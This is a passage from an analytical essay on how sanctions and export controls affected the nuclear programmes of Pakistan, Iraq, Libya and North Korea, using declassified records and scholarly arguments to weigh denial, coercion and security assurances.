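This denial succeeded but did not end the weapons programme, because Pakistan was already working on another route to a bomb. Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium to weapons grade, and the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1960 to keep the technology secret. The National Security Archive records that John McCone, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, knew that secrecy might fail but thought it "worth trying". It failed in the Netherlands, where Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm. He went home in the mid-1970s with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. Dutch officials had suspected him of spying in 1975, and that may have been the best chance to stop the programme.

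The Carnegie Endowment compares export controls to a filter, because officials must decide in advance which components to restrict. An order for a complete centrifuge would have alarmed any supplier, so Khan's buyers ordered the parts separately. The trigger list covered only goods made specifically for nuclear use, and many of the parts also had ordinary industrial uses. Pakistan bought the parts through embassies, front companies and false customers.

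In 1978 British customs officials noticed a suspicious pattern in Pakistan's orders for inverters, electrical equipment that centrifuge plants need. Britain banned their export, but too late to stop a shipment, and Pakistan soon learned to make its own. Britain also wanted the suppliers to add such dual-use goods to the trigger list, but the other members did not agree for many years. Macdonald, another of Miller's reviewers, cites accounts in which the group had only a limited effect until the 1990s.

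American intelligence had been watching the French plant. Its analysts assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium and that they would probably notice any secret centrifuge project. The State Department also misjudged China, writing in November 1978 that it did not believe Beijing would help Pakistan acquire a nuclear capability. According to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), the two countries had been cooperating since 1976. Pakistan helped with China's enrichment programme, and China supplied uranium in the form that centrifuges use. China was not a member of the suppliers' group, so the group's rules did not bind it.

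The United States and Britain now tried to close the gaps case by case. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes formal requests to the other supplier countries to block particular sales. The United States sent about 300 in three years. West German officials replied that their controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already made large purchases there. Swedish officials worried about how to stop goods that were not on any control list. A Belgian diplomat doubted that Pakistan would voluntarily give up what Bhutto had started. In November 1979, Carter's envoy Gerard Smith asked British, French, Dutch and West German officials to take a tougher line and found "little enthusiasm".

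Exporters wanted the orders, and many of their managers thought the sales were inevitable. According to a study from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reviewed, weak export controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers were the two strongest factors in the network's success.

### Sanctions that followed the war in Afghanistan

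In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan because of the enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. Congress waived the sanctions in 1981. Pakistan then received about $600 million a year in American military and economic aid while it developed its nuclear capability.

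Pakistan's leaders learned from the waiver that the penalty depended on what the United States needed from Pakistan as well as on what Pakistan was building. After the invasion, CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials believed the United States was "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability". This is only an American reading of Pakistani opinion, but it is closer to direct evidence of a target's beliefs than most of what exists for South Korea or Taiwan.

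President Reagan replaced the demand to stop with a set of limits. At a meeting in Washington in December 1982, he told Zia that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, pass the technology to others or reprocess fuel outside international inspection. In a later letter, covered in the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, he asked Zia to keep enrichment to five per cent, enough for reactor fuel but far too low for a bomb. Some officials thought Pakistan should face sanctions if it exceeded that level, but the letter did not directly threaten to cut aid.

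In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed US aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept certifying this for years. Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes senior officials obscuring Pakistan's nuclear work to protect the aid, even as they wrote to one another about Pakistan's lies and broken assurances. Because the amendment cut off aid only if Pakistan possessed a device, Pakistan could come very close to having one without losing any money.

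The administration had another reason besides the Afghan war to continue the aid. When it proposed a further $4.02 billion over six years, Time reported that officials feared a cut-off would push Pakistan into producing weapons. But a threat to cut off aid becomes hard to believe if it is never carried out. A declassified American paper in Asia News Network's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* described a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear work, which would seriously damage the credibility of American nonproliferation policy everywhere, and refusing to accept it, which would end the security relationship.

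Washington mostly accepted Pakistan's nuclear programme. In November 1989, Glenn told the Senate that Pakistan had broken its pledge not to enrich uranium above five per cent (*Nuclear Arms Race in South Asia*, 1989). The press had already reported that the administration had released Pakistan from that pledge.

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and American aid and arms sales stopped. The decision had a good legal basis, because the programme had advanced. But Pakistan's leaders could also conclude that they had kept the aid for as long as they were useful and lost it soon after the war ended. If they drew that conclusion, the sanctions gave them little reason to think that nuclear restraint would bring the aid back.

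India carried out nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Washington imposed further sanctions on both countries, as American law required. The threat of sanctions had little force against Pakistan because it had already gone without most American aid for more than seven years. Pakistan also had cause to think the policy one-sided. A month before the tests, *Benign Neglect Is a Dangerous Nuclear Policy*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, criticised Washington for punishing Pakistan while mostly ignoring India's more developed programme.

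After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan, and it lifted the nuclear sanctions that month. In 2003 investigators exposed Khan's network, which had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan reportedly would not let American officials question Khan. Cronin and colleagues record that Congress still funded the start of a new five-year, $3 billion aid package.

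The record does not show that firm sanctions would have stopped the programme. Pakistan kept working while sanctions were in force from 1979 to 1981 and again in the 1990s, and the State Department had noted in 1978 that Pakistan's fear of India was "undiminished". But the waivers meant that the threat of sanctions went untested in the 1980s, when it might have hurt most. With Soviet troops across the border, Pakistan had more use for American arms than at any other time, but the United States also had more need of Pakistan. Miller's two conditions, a dependent target and a believable threat, were rarely present together.

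### Keeping the bomb untested

The policy had some effect, though it did not stop the bomb. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) argue that Washington tried to stop the nuclear programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing and turning devices into usable weapons. They reject the common view that it did little about these programmes. Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes informal understandings under which the United States overlooked the programmes as long as these countries did not test.

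Pakistan held back from testing a bomb for more than a decade after it probably could have done so. In 1981, State Department intelligence thought Pakistan could already produce a workable device but would not have enough enriched uranium for a test until 1983. A test would have been impossible to hide and would have forced the US president to stop the aid. Pakistan did break the limits on enrichment levels and technology sales, which were much easier to conceal.

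Pakistan had reasons besides American pressure to delay a test. In 1978 a French official thought that Pakistan might want a bomb to resist Indian blackmail but leave it untested to avoid an international outcry. In 1979 the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, said he would act at once to "smash" a Pakistani bomb if he learned that a test was coming. An untested capability gave Pakistan much of the protection it wanted at lower risk. After India tested in 1998, holding back might have looked like weakness, and a test became much more valuable to Pakistan. Sanctions had probably helped to restrain Pakistan before India's tests, but they did not restrain it afterwards.

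### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

Pakistan had to steal and import much of its enrichment technology. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. The technology has stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing has improved. Plants using these centrifuges are also very hard to detect, so outsiders might not know that one existed.

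His evidence is mainly historical. He studied the centrifuge programmes of some twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources that many developing countries could now match. In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions*, he says that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s and that poor management is the main remaining obstacle.

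Most countries that could build a bomb have not built one. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges but never went on to make weapons. If so many capable states have held back, a lack of technology cannot be what restrains them, and Kemp concludes that governments should focus more on the fears and desire for status that make states want a bomb.

Evidence from Pakistan suggests that controls can still delay a programme by years. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency helped run the campaign of requests to suppliers, which was meant to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers and managers by forcing it to make things it would rather have bought. In an August 1981 report by one of its officials, Richard Williamson, the agency claimed that tighter controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment work by two years (National Security Archive, 2011). Williamson cited centrifuge parts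 that France and Switzerland had blocked, though 1,000 of the French parts had already reached Pakistan.

The agency was judging its own work, and nobody can observe how fast Pakistan would have gone without the controls, but forecasts allow a rough check. In January 1979 American intelligence thought that Pakistan could test a uranium weapon by 1983, but more likely in 1984. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, says Pakistan first had enough enriched uranium for a bomb in the mid-1980s. These dates are consistent with a delay of a year or two, but probably not a much longer one, and technical trouble alone could have caused it. The cancellation of the French plant probably delayed Pakistan longer, because it prevented large-scale plutonium production for many years.

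These findings are easier to reconcile with Kemp's than they first appear, because Kemp is asking whether a state can succeed in the end, while Williamson was trying to slow one down. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* summarises an American study from the early years of the centrifuge, which found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. Pakistan's heavy spending on imports suggests that its officials thought the same. Kemp's list also includes industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, which are weak evidence of what Pakistan could have done alone in 1976.

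His remedy would also have been hard to apply. In the spring of 1979 the Carter administration tried to address Pakistan's motive directly by proposing mutual nuclear restraint to India and Pakistan. India was not interested, and Pakistani officials regarded a nuclear capability as essential to national survival. The attempt failed within months, while the export campaign at least blocked some shipments.

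Controls also had a lasting drawback, because Pakistan had to learn to make each part it could not buy. By 1987 the scientists at Khan's laboratory were publishing papers on more advanced centrifuges. Around then, Khan seems to have begun ordering more components than Pakistan needed. The surplus went into the network that supplied other countries, so those countries no longer had to get everything past the Western suppliers' controls.

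## Iraq and Libya: governments that disarmed under sanctions and later fell

Iraq and Libya both gave up nuclear weapons programmes while under sanctions. Neither depended on American aid or protection, so under Miller's theory sanctions should have had little effect on either. Iraq abandoned its programme after losing the Gulf War of 1991 but never convinced the United States that it had done so, and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that December in a negotiated deal. Eight years later, rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

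### What the Osirak strike changed

In the 1970s France sold Iraq a nuclear complex known as Osirak, with two research reactors under international inspection. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein, who became Iraq's president in 1979, would use it to make a nuclear weapon, and bombed it on 7 June 1981.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer finds that the attack on the reactor set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Her 2011 policy brief for International Security, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted the reactor to give its scientists experience and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons in it.

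After the strike, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. He also told his scientists to avoid foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), explains that this ruled out plutonium and the large-scale use of centrifuges. Iraq made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight, and first separated some uranium in January 1986.

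Saddam was interested in a bomb before the Israeli strike. By Pauly's account, he ordered scientists to explore a weapons option in 1979, and the war with Iran, which began in 1980, might have led him to a full programme anyway. But the strike turned that exploration into an organised effort. Israeli intelligence heard nothing about the secret enrichment work until 1989, and its scale surprised the United States in 1991. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the strike lowered *p* for some years and probably raised *V*, because Saddam now wanted a bomb more.

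Petrovics finds a similar risk in *The Right Tool for the Job*, a statistical study of weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012. Coercive policies were the most likely to speed up a programme, and lasting offers of cooperation did the most to reverse one. Part of this difference may arise because governments reserve coercion for the most determined states.

Saddam interrupted his own nuclear programme by invading Kuwait in August 1990. The United Nations cut off Iraq's trade that month. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months, but American bombing destroyed the main nuclear sites early in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would otherwise probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s.

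### Disarmed but not believed

In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under inspection. The sanctions would stay until it did, and a breach would also end the ceasefire. Saddam at first told his scientists to restart the centrifuge work, then changed his mind under the threat of another war. He had the remaining weapons and the evidence of them destroyed in secret, and his officials declared only what they thought the inspectors already knew. He expected the inspections to be short and the sanctions to end soon afterwards.

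This concealment backfired because whenever the inspectors found something new, Washington concluded that Iraq was hiding more. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how both new revelations and continued denial made the UN less likely to lift the sanctions. Lower-ranking officials also feared that disclosures would anger Saddam, even when he had authorised them. In August 1991, in a meeting he recorded, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and had not received even a piece of bread in return.

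The United States gave him some reason to think so. When Iraq agreed to long-term monitoring of its factories and laboratories, Russia and France wanted the Security Council to acknowledge the concession, but the United States and Britain blocked the statement. In 1994 Saddam provoked a crisis on the Kuwaiti border, hoping to split the countries that supported sanctions. The following year Kamil defected, and Iraq disclosed much more because it assumed he had already told the inspectors. By 1998 the Clinton administration had made clear that sanctions would remain as long as Saddam stayed in power. The inspectors left that December, just before a new round of American and British bombing.

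This was an example of the assurance dilemma. In the decision rule, the expected loss from sanctions counts against a programme only if stopping the programme would avoid it. The state under export controls in the earlier example held back because its *pV* of 20 was below the combined cost of 30. If it expects the same sanctions either way, it compares 20 with the programme's own cost of 10 and goes ahead. Saddam, however, did not restart his nuclear programme even after he lost hope of sanctions relief, probably because he lacked money and equipment and feared an attack.

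Inspectors returned in November 2002, as the United States threatened to invade. In four months they carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council in March 2003 that inspectors had found no sign of renewed nuclear work. The United States invaded that month and overthrew Saddam within weeks. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that it quickly became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 but hoped to rebuild some weapons capability once sanctions were gone. A new Iraqi government executed him in 2006.

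### The case that sanctions worked

The sanctions scholars Lopez and Cortright (2004) argued in Foreign Affairs that the absence of banned weapons in Iraq was evidence that sanctions and inspections had succeeded. Sanctions denied the government up to $250 billion in oil revenue, and military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. Iraq still earned about $10 billion illegally between 1997 and 2002, but most of the smuggling money went to the army, the security services, palaces and bribes, which left too little for a large weapons programme. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships in ten years, and in 1995 the CIA intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan on their way to Iraq.

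Sanctions also helped keep the inspections going. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's senior ministers, reportedly told inspectors that Iraq cooperated only because it wanted to rejoin the international community and, above all, to end the sanctions. In 1995 the chief inspector used the prospect of longer sanctions to get Iraq to disclose its past work on a nerve gas.

This is strong evidence of denial, but weaker evidence that sanctions changed Saddam's mind, because he gave up the nuclear programme in 1991, just after a war that had destroyed much of it and while under threat of another. If he still hoped to rebuild later, as the Iraq Survey Group believed, then sanctions mostly postponed his ambitions. Lopez and Cortright also argue that sanctions were effective in combination with inspections, rather than alone.

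Lopez and Cortright acknowledge that sanctions and war damage contributed to hundreds of thousands of preventable child deaths. According to a reader's letter in The Nation's *Killing Sanctions in Iraq*, Cortright had put the deaths of children under five at 350,000, while critics usually spoke of a million deaths in all. These numbers are now in serious doubt. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that the Iraqi government had rigged the main survey behind the high estimates, noting that surveys taken after the invasion found no such surge in child deaths. Nobody disputes that ordinary Iraqis became much poorer while Saddam's circle protected itself, so sanctions hurt the country far more than they hurt the people who made its nuclear decisions.

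In *End UN Sanctions Against Iraq*, Cortright and Lopez (1999) argued for suspending the sanctions because the harm far outweighed whatever they were still achieving. Their later article defends a different system, the "smart" sanctions of May 2002, which let civilian trade through and concentrated on military goods. They believed this system could have lasted indefinitely, but the war began less than a year after it was introduced, so we don't know whether they were right.

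Hans Blix, who led the last inspections, wrote that the world "had succeeded in disarming Iraq without knowing it". Lopez and Cortright blame American intelligence for ignoring the evidence, but the sanctions policy also failed seriously, because it was supposed to make other countries safe from Iraqi weapons and could not stop a war over weapons that no longer existed. Iraq's concealment and America's refusal to reward partial compliance both contributed to that failure.

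### Libya's deal in 2003

Gaddafi seized power in 1969 and was looking for a bomb within a year. China refused to supply one, as did Pakistan and India later in the 1970s. Libya then tried to build its own, starting with a Soviet research reactor and imported uranium. It revived this effort in 1995 and turned to Khan's network, which supplied 20 complete centrifuges, most of the parts for another 200 and, around the end of 2001, a bomb design.

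On 19 December 2003 Gaddafi agreed to dismantle his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors in. American troops had captured Saddam six days earlier. Vice President Cheney called the agreement one of the great by-products of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while officials who had negotiated with Libya gave more of the credit to diplomacy. Jentleson and Whytock conclude in *Who "Won" Libya?* that force played a part but probably not the most important one.

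Sanctions had put pressure on Libya for longer. The UN imposed them in 1992 because Libya would not hand over two men accused of blowing up an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people. These sanctions were about terrorism and did not require nuclear disarmament, and Libya revived its nuclear programme while they were in force. They did help persuade Libya to hand over the suspects in 1999, when the UN suspended the sanctions.

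American sanctions remained, and Washington tied them to Libya's weapons programmes. The sanctions were especially damaging because Libya's oil industry used American equipment. The head of its national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had searched junkyards for parts to recondition. In 1998 Gaddafi had sided with officials who wanted foreign investment over those who wanted to keep defying the West, which fits Solingen's theory about rulers who need trade. But Libya was not desperate by 2003, because its oil revenue had roughly doubled since 1998 as prices recovered. The prospect of investment probably attracted it more than relief from immediate hardship.

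In secret talks in May 1999, almost four years before the Iraq war, Libya offered to end its weapons programmes. This is the best evidence against fear of invasion as the main cause of its disarmament. The Clinton administration wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first. Libya still ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges in 2000, perhaps as a bargaining chip, or to build a bomb if the talks failed. The weapons negotiations became serious only after a British minister raised the subject with Gaddafi in August 2002, when an American attack on Iraq was already a real possibility. Fear of invasion probably hastened a deal that he was already considering.

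In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. Soon afterwards, Libya let American and British experts inspect its weapons sites. Libya had started negotiating before the interception, but the interception helps to explain why it disclosed so much. One observer said that the Libyans "saw how much we knew about what they were doing". Saddam had likewise made his fullest admissions after Kamil's defection, when he thought the secrets were already out.

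Gaddafi also wanted a promise that he could stay in power. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had tried to bring him down, and in 1986 American aircraft bombed his family compound. He responded with more terrorism. American demands narrowed in the 1990s, but Libya asked for reassurance at every stage. Before Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects, the UN secretary-general assured Gaddafi in writing that the trial would not be used to undermine his government. In 2003 one of the last obstacles to the weapons deal was his insistence that the United States give up the goal of removing him. Jentleson and Whytock call these assurances "absolutely crucial".

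Their account relies heavily on Western officials, who had their own policies to defend, and they had nothing like Saddam's recordings to show what Gaddafi said in private. Still, the explanations are compatible. The interception lowered his chance of success, the Iraq war made refusal look more dangerous, American sanctions gave him something to gain by agreeing, and the promise made a bomb less valuable to him as protection.

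### Badly run programmes

Libya had achieved very little after three decades of effort. In 2002 it carried out two successful centrifuge tests, but without any nuclear material in the machines. The political scientist Jacques Hymans offers an explanation other than export controls in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). Building a bomb requires years of cooperation among scientists and engineers, who have to be free to report problems and set technical priorities. In a personal dictatorship, careers depend on pleasing the ruler, who can demand impossible deadlines, promote loyal people over competent ones and punish anyone who brings bad news. Scientists then hide their failures or stop caring about the work. Hymans argues that this is the main reason many programmes begun since about 1970 were slow or failed.

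Bad management slowed Iraq's nuclear programme but did not make success impossible. In 1985 a senior nuclear official promised Saddam results by 1990, apparently without consulting his colleagues, and Kamil's six-month deadline was no more realistic. Braut-Hegghammer finds "gross inefficiencies" in the programme, but also concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability by 1991.

Libya's case supports Hymans's argument more strongly, because Khan's network gave Libya a way around the controls. Libya bought a uranium conversion plant in the 1980s but did not assemble it until 1998. Pakistan also faced export controls, yet it had enough enriched uranium for a weapon about a decade after Khan returned there. If controls were the main obstacle, it is hard to explain why Libya did so much worse than Pakistan.

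But controls and bad management can reinforce each other. A competent organisation can learn to make a part it cannot buy, as Pakistan did, while a badly run one needs finished equipment and may be stuck without it. Fear of detection also kept Iraq from ordering some equipment. A long delay in a dictatorship's programme is therefore poor evidence that export controls worked, unless there is evidence of what the programme tried to buy and could not replace.

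### Gaddafi's fall and the next government's choice

In early 2011 Gaddafi used force against a rebellion. *NATO's Libya Campaign 2011* (Wedgwood and Dorn, 2015) records that the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and that NATO's campaign lasted seven months. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October. Defenders of the intervention usually say it prevented a massacre in Benghazi, a claim that *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* questions. International Security's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO's main aim was to overthrow Gaddafi, even if that meant more harm to Libyans.

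The intervention did not arise from a nuclear dispute, and the governments that made the 2003 deal had not promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. Keeping the programme might not have saved him either. American intelligence agencies had thought that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, but later judged that they had overestimated the programme. Continuing it might also have brought an attack sooner.

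Other rulers could still see that Gaddafi gave up his programme in return for being left in place, and that the United States and Britain then helped to remove him. Saddam had also destroyed his weapons and lost power anyway. Sanctions helped to disarm both governments, but what happened to them made it harder to persuade the next government to disarm, and North Korea soon cited both as reasons to keep its bomb. In the earlier example, a state held back because of an assurance that halved the value of success. If a ruler stops believing the assurance, he goes ahead under the same sanctions, and stopping him by punishment alone would take more than twice the expected loss.

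## North Korea: nuclear weapons as insurance for the regime

North Korea also came under heavy sanctions, but it kept its programme, and the Kim family, which has ruled since 1948, is still in power. The country joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Miller and Narang (2018) point out in *North Korea defied theoretical odds* that it had little chance of success according to most theories of proliferation. It was poor, risked a preventive attack and was a personal dictatorship, the kind of government that Hymans expects to run such a programme badly.

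### Bargains over sanctions and security

In 1992 inspectors found evidence that North Korea had secretly separated plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The dispute nearly led to war in June 1994. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production under the Agreed Framework. The United States promised to ease trade restrictions and to give a formal assurance that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. It also promised two power reactors, and fuel oil until the first was ready. Washington was slow to lift sanctions and the reactors fell years behind schedule, while North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium.

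American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002, nine months after President George W. Bush had grouped it with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil". North Korea offered to settle the matter in return for a non-aggression treaty. Bush said he had no intention of invading but refused to negotiate until the enrichment stopped. He offered no relief from sanctions, and the United States and its allies cut off the fuel oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and a month later announced that it was leaving the NPT.

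China then hosted six-party talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons. The United States declared it would not attack or invade, and the other parties offered energy and trade but no firm schedule for lifting sanctions. That month, the US Treasury acted against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea stayed away from the talks and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Under a second agreement in 2007, it got the money back and shut down Yongbyon. In 2008 the United States lifted some trade restrictions and took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks collapsed that winter over how to verify what North Korea had declared.

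President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018 and promised him unspecified security guarantees. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon if the UN lifted its main economic sanctions. According to Hindustan Times' *'Kim Jong Un a friend'*, the talks failed over how much of the programme North Korea would dismantle and how much relief it would get. The North Korean foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, said afterwards that security guarantees mattered more to his country than sanctions relief, but that it had asked for relief because it thought Washington would find military concessions harder to make.

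The American offers on security were mostly statements of intent, which a later president could drop. North Korea mostly offered to close plants at Yongbyon, which it could largely do without because by 2019 it had enrichment sites elsewhere.

### Who pays for the bomb

Early UN sanctions mainly covered arms and luxury goods. After the tests of 2016 and 2017, the Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, and limited its oil imports. KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency, publishes estimates of the North's trade, but these exclude smuggling and trade between the two Koreas.

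| Year | Exports | Total trade | Weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.82bn | $6.55bn | Fourth and fifth nuclear tests |
| 2017 | $1.77bn | $5.55bn | Sixth nuclear test, first intercontinental missile tests |
| 2018 | $0.24bn | $2.84bn | No nuclear or missile tests |
| 2019 | $0.28bn | $3.24bn | Short-range missile tests resume |
| 2020 | $0.09bn | $0.86bn | Short-range missile tests continue |

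North Korea's exports fell by more than 90 per cent in two years, and Kim's request for sanctions relief in Hanoi suggests that he felt the pressure. But he began his diplomacy in January 2018, before most of the decline in exports and just after declaring his nuclear force complete. He may have stopped testing because he already had the weapons he needed.

Outlook India's *Kim Jong Un Shows His Nuclear Warheads, Days After Snubbing Trump's Offer* reports expert estimates that North Korea made enough material for about six bombs a year during Trump's first term, when the sanctions were at their tightest. North Korea mines its own uranium and builds its own centrifuges, so a ban on coal exports does little to stop either. The sanctions may have slowed the expansion of its plants, but there is no good way to measure this.

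In 2020 North Korea closed its borders to keep out Covid-19, and its trade fell by almost three-quarters in a year, proportionally more than it had under the sanctions. The government kept control despite this self-imposed loss, so it will not give up its main weapon to avoid a smaller loss from sanctions.

Ordinary North Koreans bear most of the hardship. At least several hundred thousand people died in the famine of the 1990s, which was caused more by the loss of Soviet aid, floods and bad farm policy than by sanctions. Kim admits that the nuclear programme itself made people go hungry, saying in his *Policy Speech at the Seventh Session of the 14th Supreme People's Assembly* (2022) that children and adults had to "suffer from greater hunger" while the country built its nuclear forces. The people who could threaten Kim live better. The state decides who may live in Pyongyang, and senior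 officials depend on it for apartments, cars and imported goods. The UN has banned sales of luxury goods to North Korea since 2006, yet Kim still travels in foreign limousines, including one given to him by President Putin.

China has accounted for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded foreign trade in most recent years. It voted for the sanctions of 2016 and 2017 and enforced them well enough to produce the fall in North Korea's exports. But China does not want the North Korean government to collapse, and the sanctions still allow it to send crude oil.

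North Korea also has income that does not appear in the trade figures. In 2018 and 2019 it imported about $5 billion more than it exported, and it must have covered the gap with reserves, credit or unrecorded earnings. Theft is one likely source. In 2024 a panel of UN experts said it was investigating suspected North Korean cyberattacks, worth about $3 billion in total, on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than five times the country's recorded exports for 2019.

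Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave North Korea a second patron. According to a September 2026 analysis in the Hindustan Times, North Korea has sent Russia shells, ballistic missiles and some 16,000 troops, and gets food, fuel and money in return. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy grew by an average of 3.4 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. In 2024 Russia ended the UN expert panel's work by vetoing its renewal, and that June the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty.

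A state that protects an ally can ask for nuclear restraint in return, as the United States did with South Korea and Taiwan. Russia has not asked North Korea for this, and the Russian foreign minister calls the North's nuclear status a "closed issue". The alliance therefore weakens the effect of sanctions on Kim without giving him any reason to limit his arsenal.

### What Kim says the weapons are for

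Kim made his 2022 speech to mark a new law on nuclear weapons. He told the assembly that Washington's final aim was to overthrow his government, and that disarming it was only the first step. He said he would keep the bomb even if sanctions lasted a hundred years. He also referred to unnamed countries that had met "a tragic end" after giving in to American pressure.

In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, North Korea's foreign ministry said the war proved that disarming under inspection invites an attack. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, it said the United States had disarmed Libya with promises of security and then attacked it. Iran has since become another example. *Has Iran Learned the North Korea Lesson* (2026), an opinion article on the American and Israeli air war against Iran, quotes Kim Jong Un as saying that events prove how right North Korea was to reject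 "the enemy's cajolery" and keep its bomb.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim sole authority to use nuclear weapons. It also orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers his command over them (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). Davenport reads this as a warning that killing the leadership would not prevent a nuclear response. In March 2026 the assembly added the automatic strike plan to the constitution (Kuhn 2026, *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's*).

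This clause is hard to explain as a way of protecting the population. If Kim were already dead, a nuclear strike on South Korea or the United States would lead to the destruction of much of his country. The threat makes more sense as protection for Kim while he is alive. But other nuclear states have also planned for the loss of their leaders, so the clause does not prove that he cares only about himself. It also binds nobody, since he could have the law changed whenever he liked. In the same law, North Korea promises not to pass nuclear technology to others, although it has done so before.

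### Motive or justification

North Korea's nuclear programme is older than the fall of Saddam or Gaddafi, so those events cannot explain why it wanted a bomb. North Korea also kept bargaining after both. Two years after the invasion of Iraq, it promised to disarm, and more than seven years after Gaddafi's death, it offered to close Yongbyon. Joel Wit, a former State Department official who negotiated with North Korea, told Kuhn that nuclear weapons were Kim's "plan B", which he chose when he could not reach a deal with the United States.

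If Wit is right, the examples of Iraq and Libya did not rule out a deal, though they may still have limited what Kim would give up. His offer in Hanoi covered the plants at Yongbyon but left him with his existing warheads, so he would still have had protection if Washington broke its word. The talks never got far enough to show whether he would ever have given up the warheads.

Some of what Kim says looks like justification. In the 2022 speech, he told his defence industry to treat the tension with the United States as "the most favourable opportunity for building up our military capability". The reasons his government gives also change with events. In *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify 'irreversible' nuclear status*, the journalist Park (2026) describes how the government began to present its arsenal as an answer to American pressure on China, in the hope of Chinese support.

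Kim also has an audience at home. He used another speech to the assembly in September 2025 to reject disarmament for good, and said that sanctions had only made the country stronger. Yang Moo-jin, a South Korean academic, told AFP that the speech was partly meant to head off instability (*North Korea's Kim open to US talks, has 'fond memories' of Trump*, 2025). An older opinion article in The Week, *Why a North Korean nuclear deal is a poison pill*, argues that giving up the bomb would mean admitting that the American threat had gone, and people would ask why they had to make such sacrifices. Kim would find it hard to give up the bomb in exchange for food after telling people that they had gone hungry to build it.

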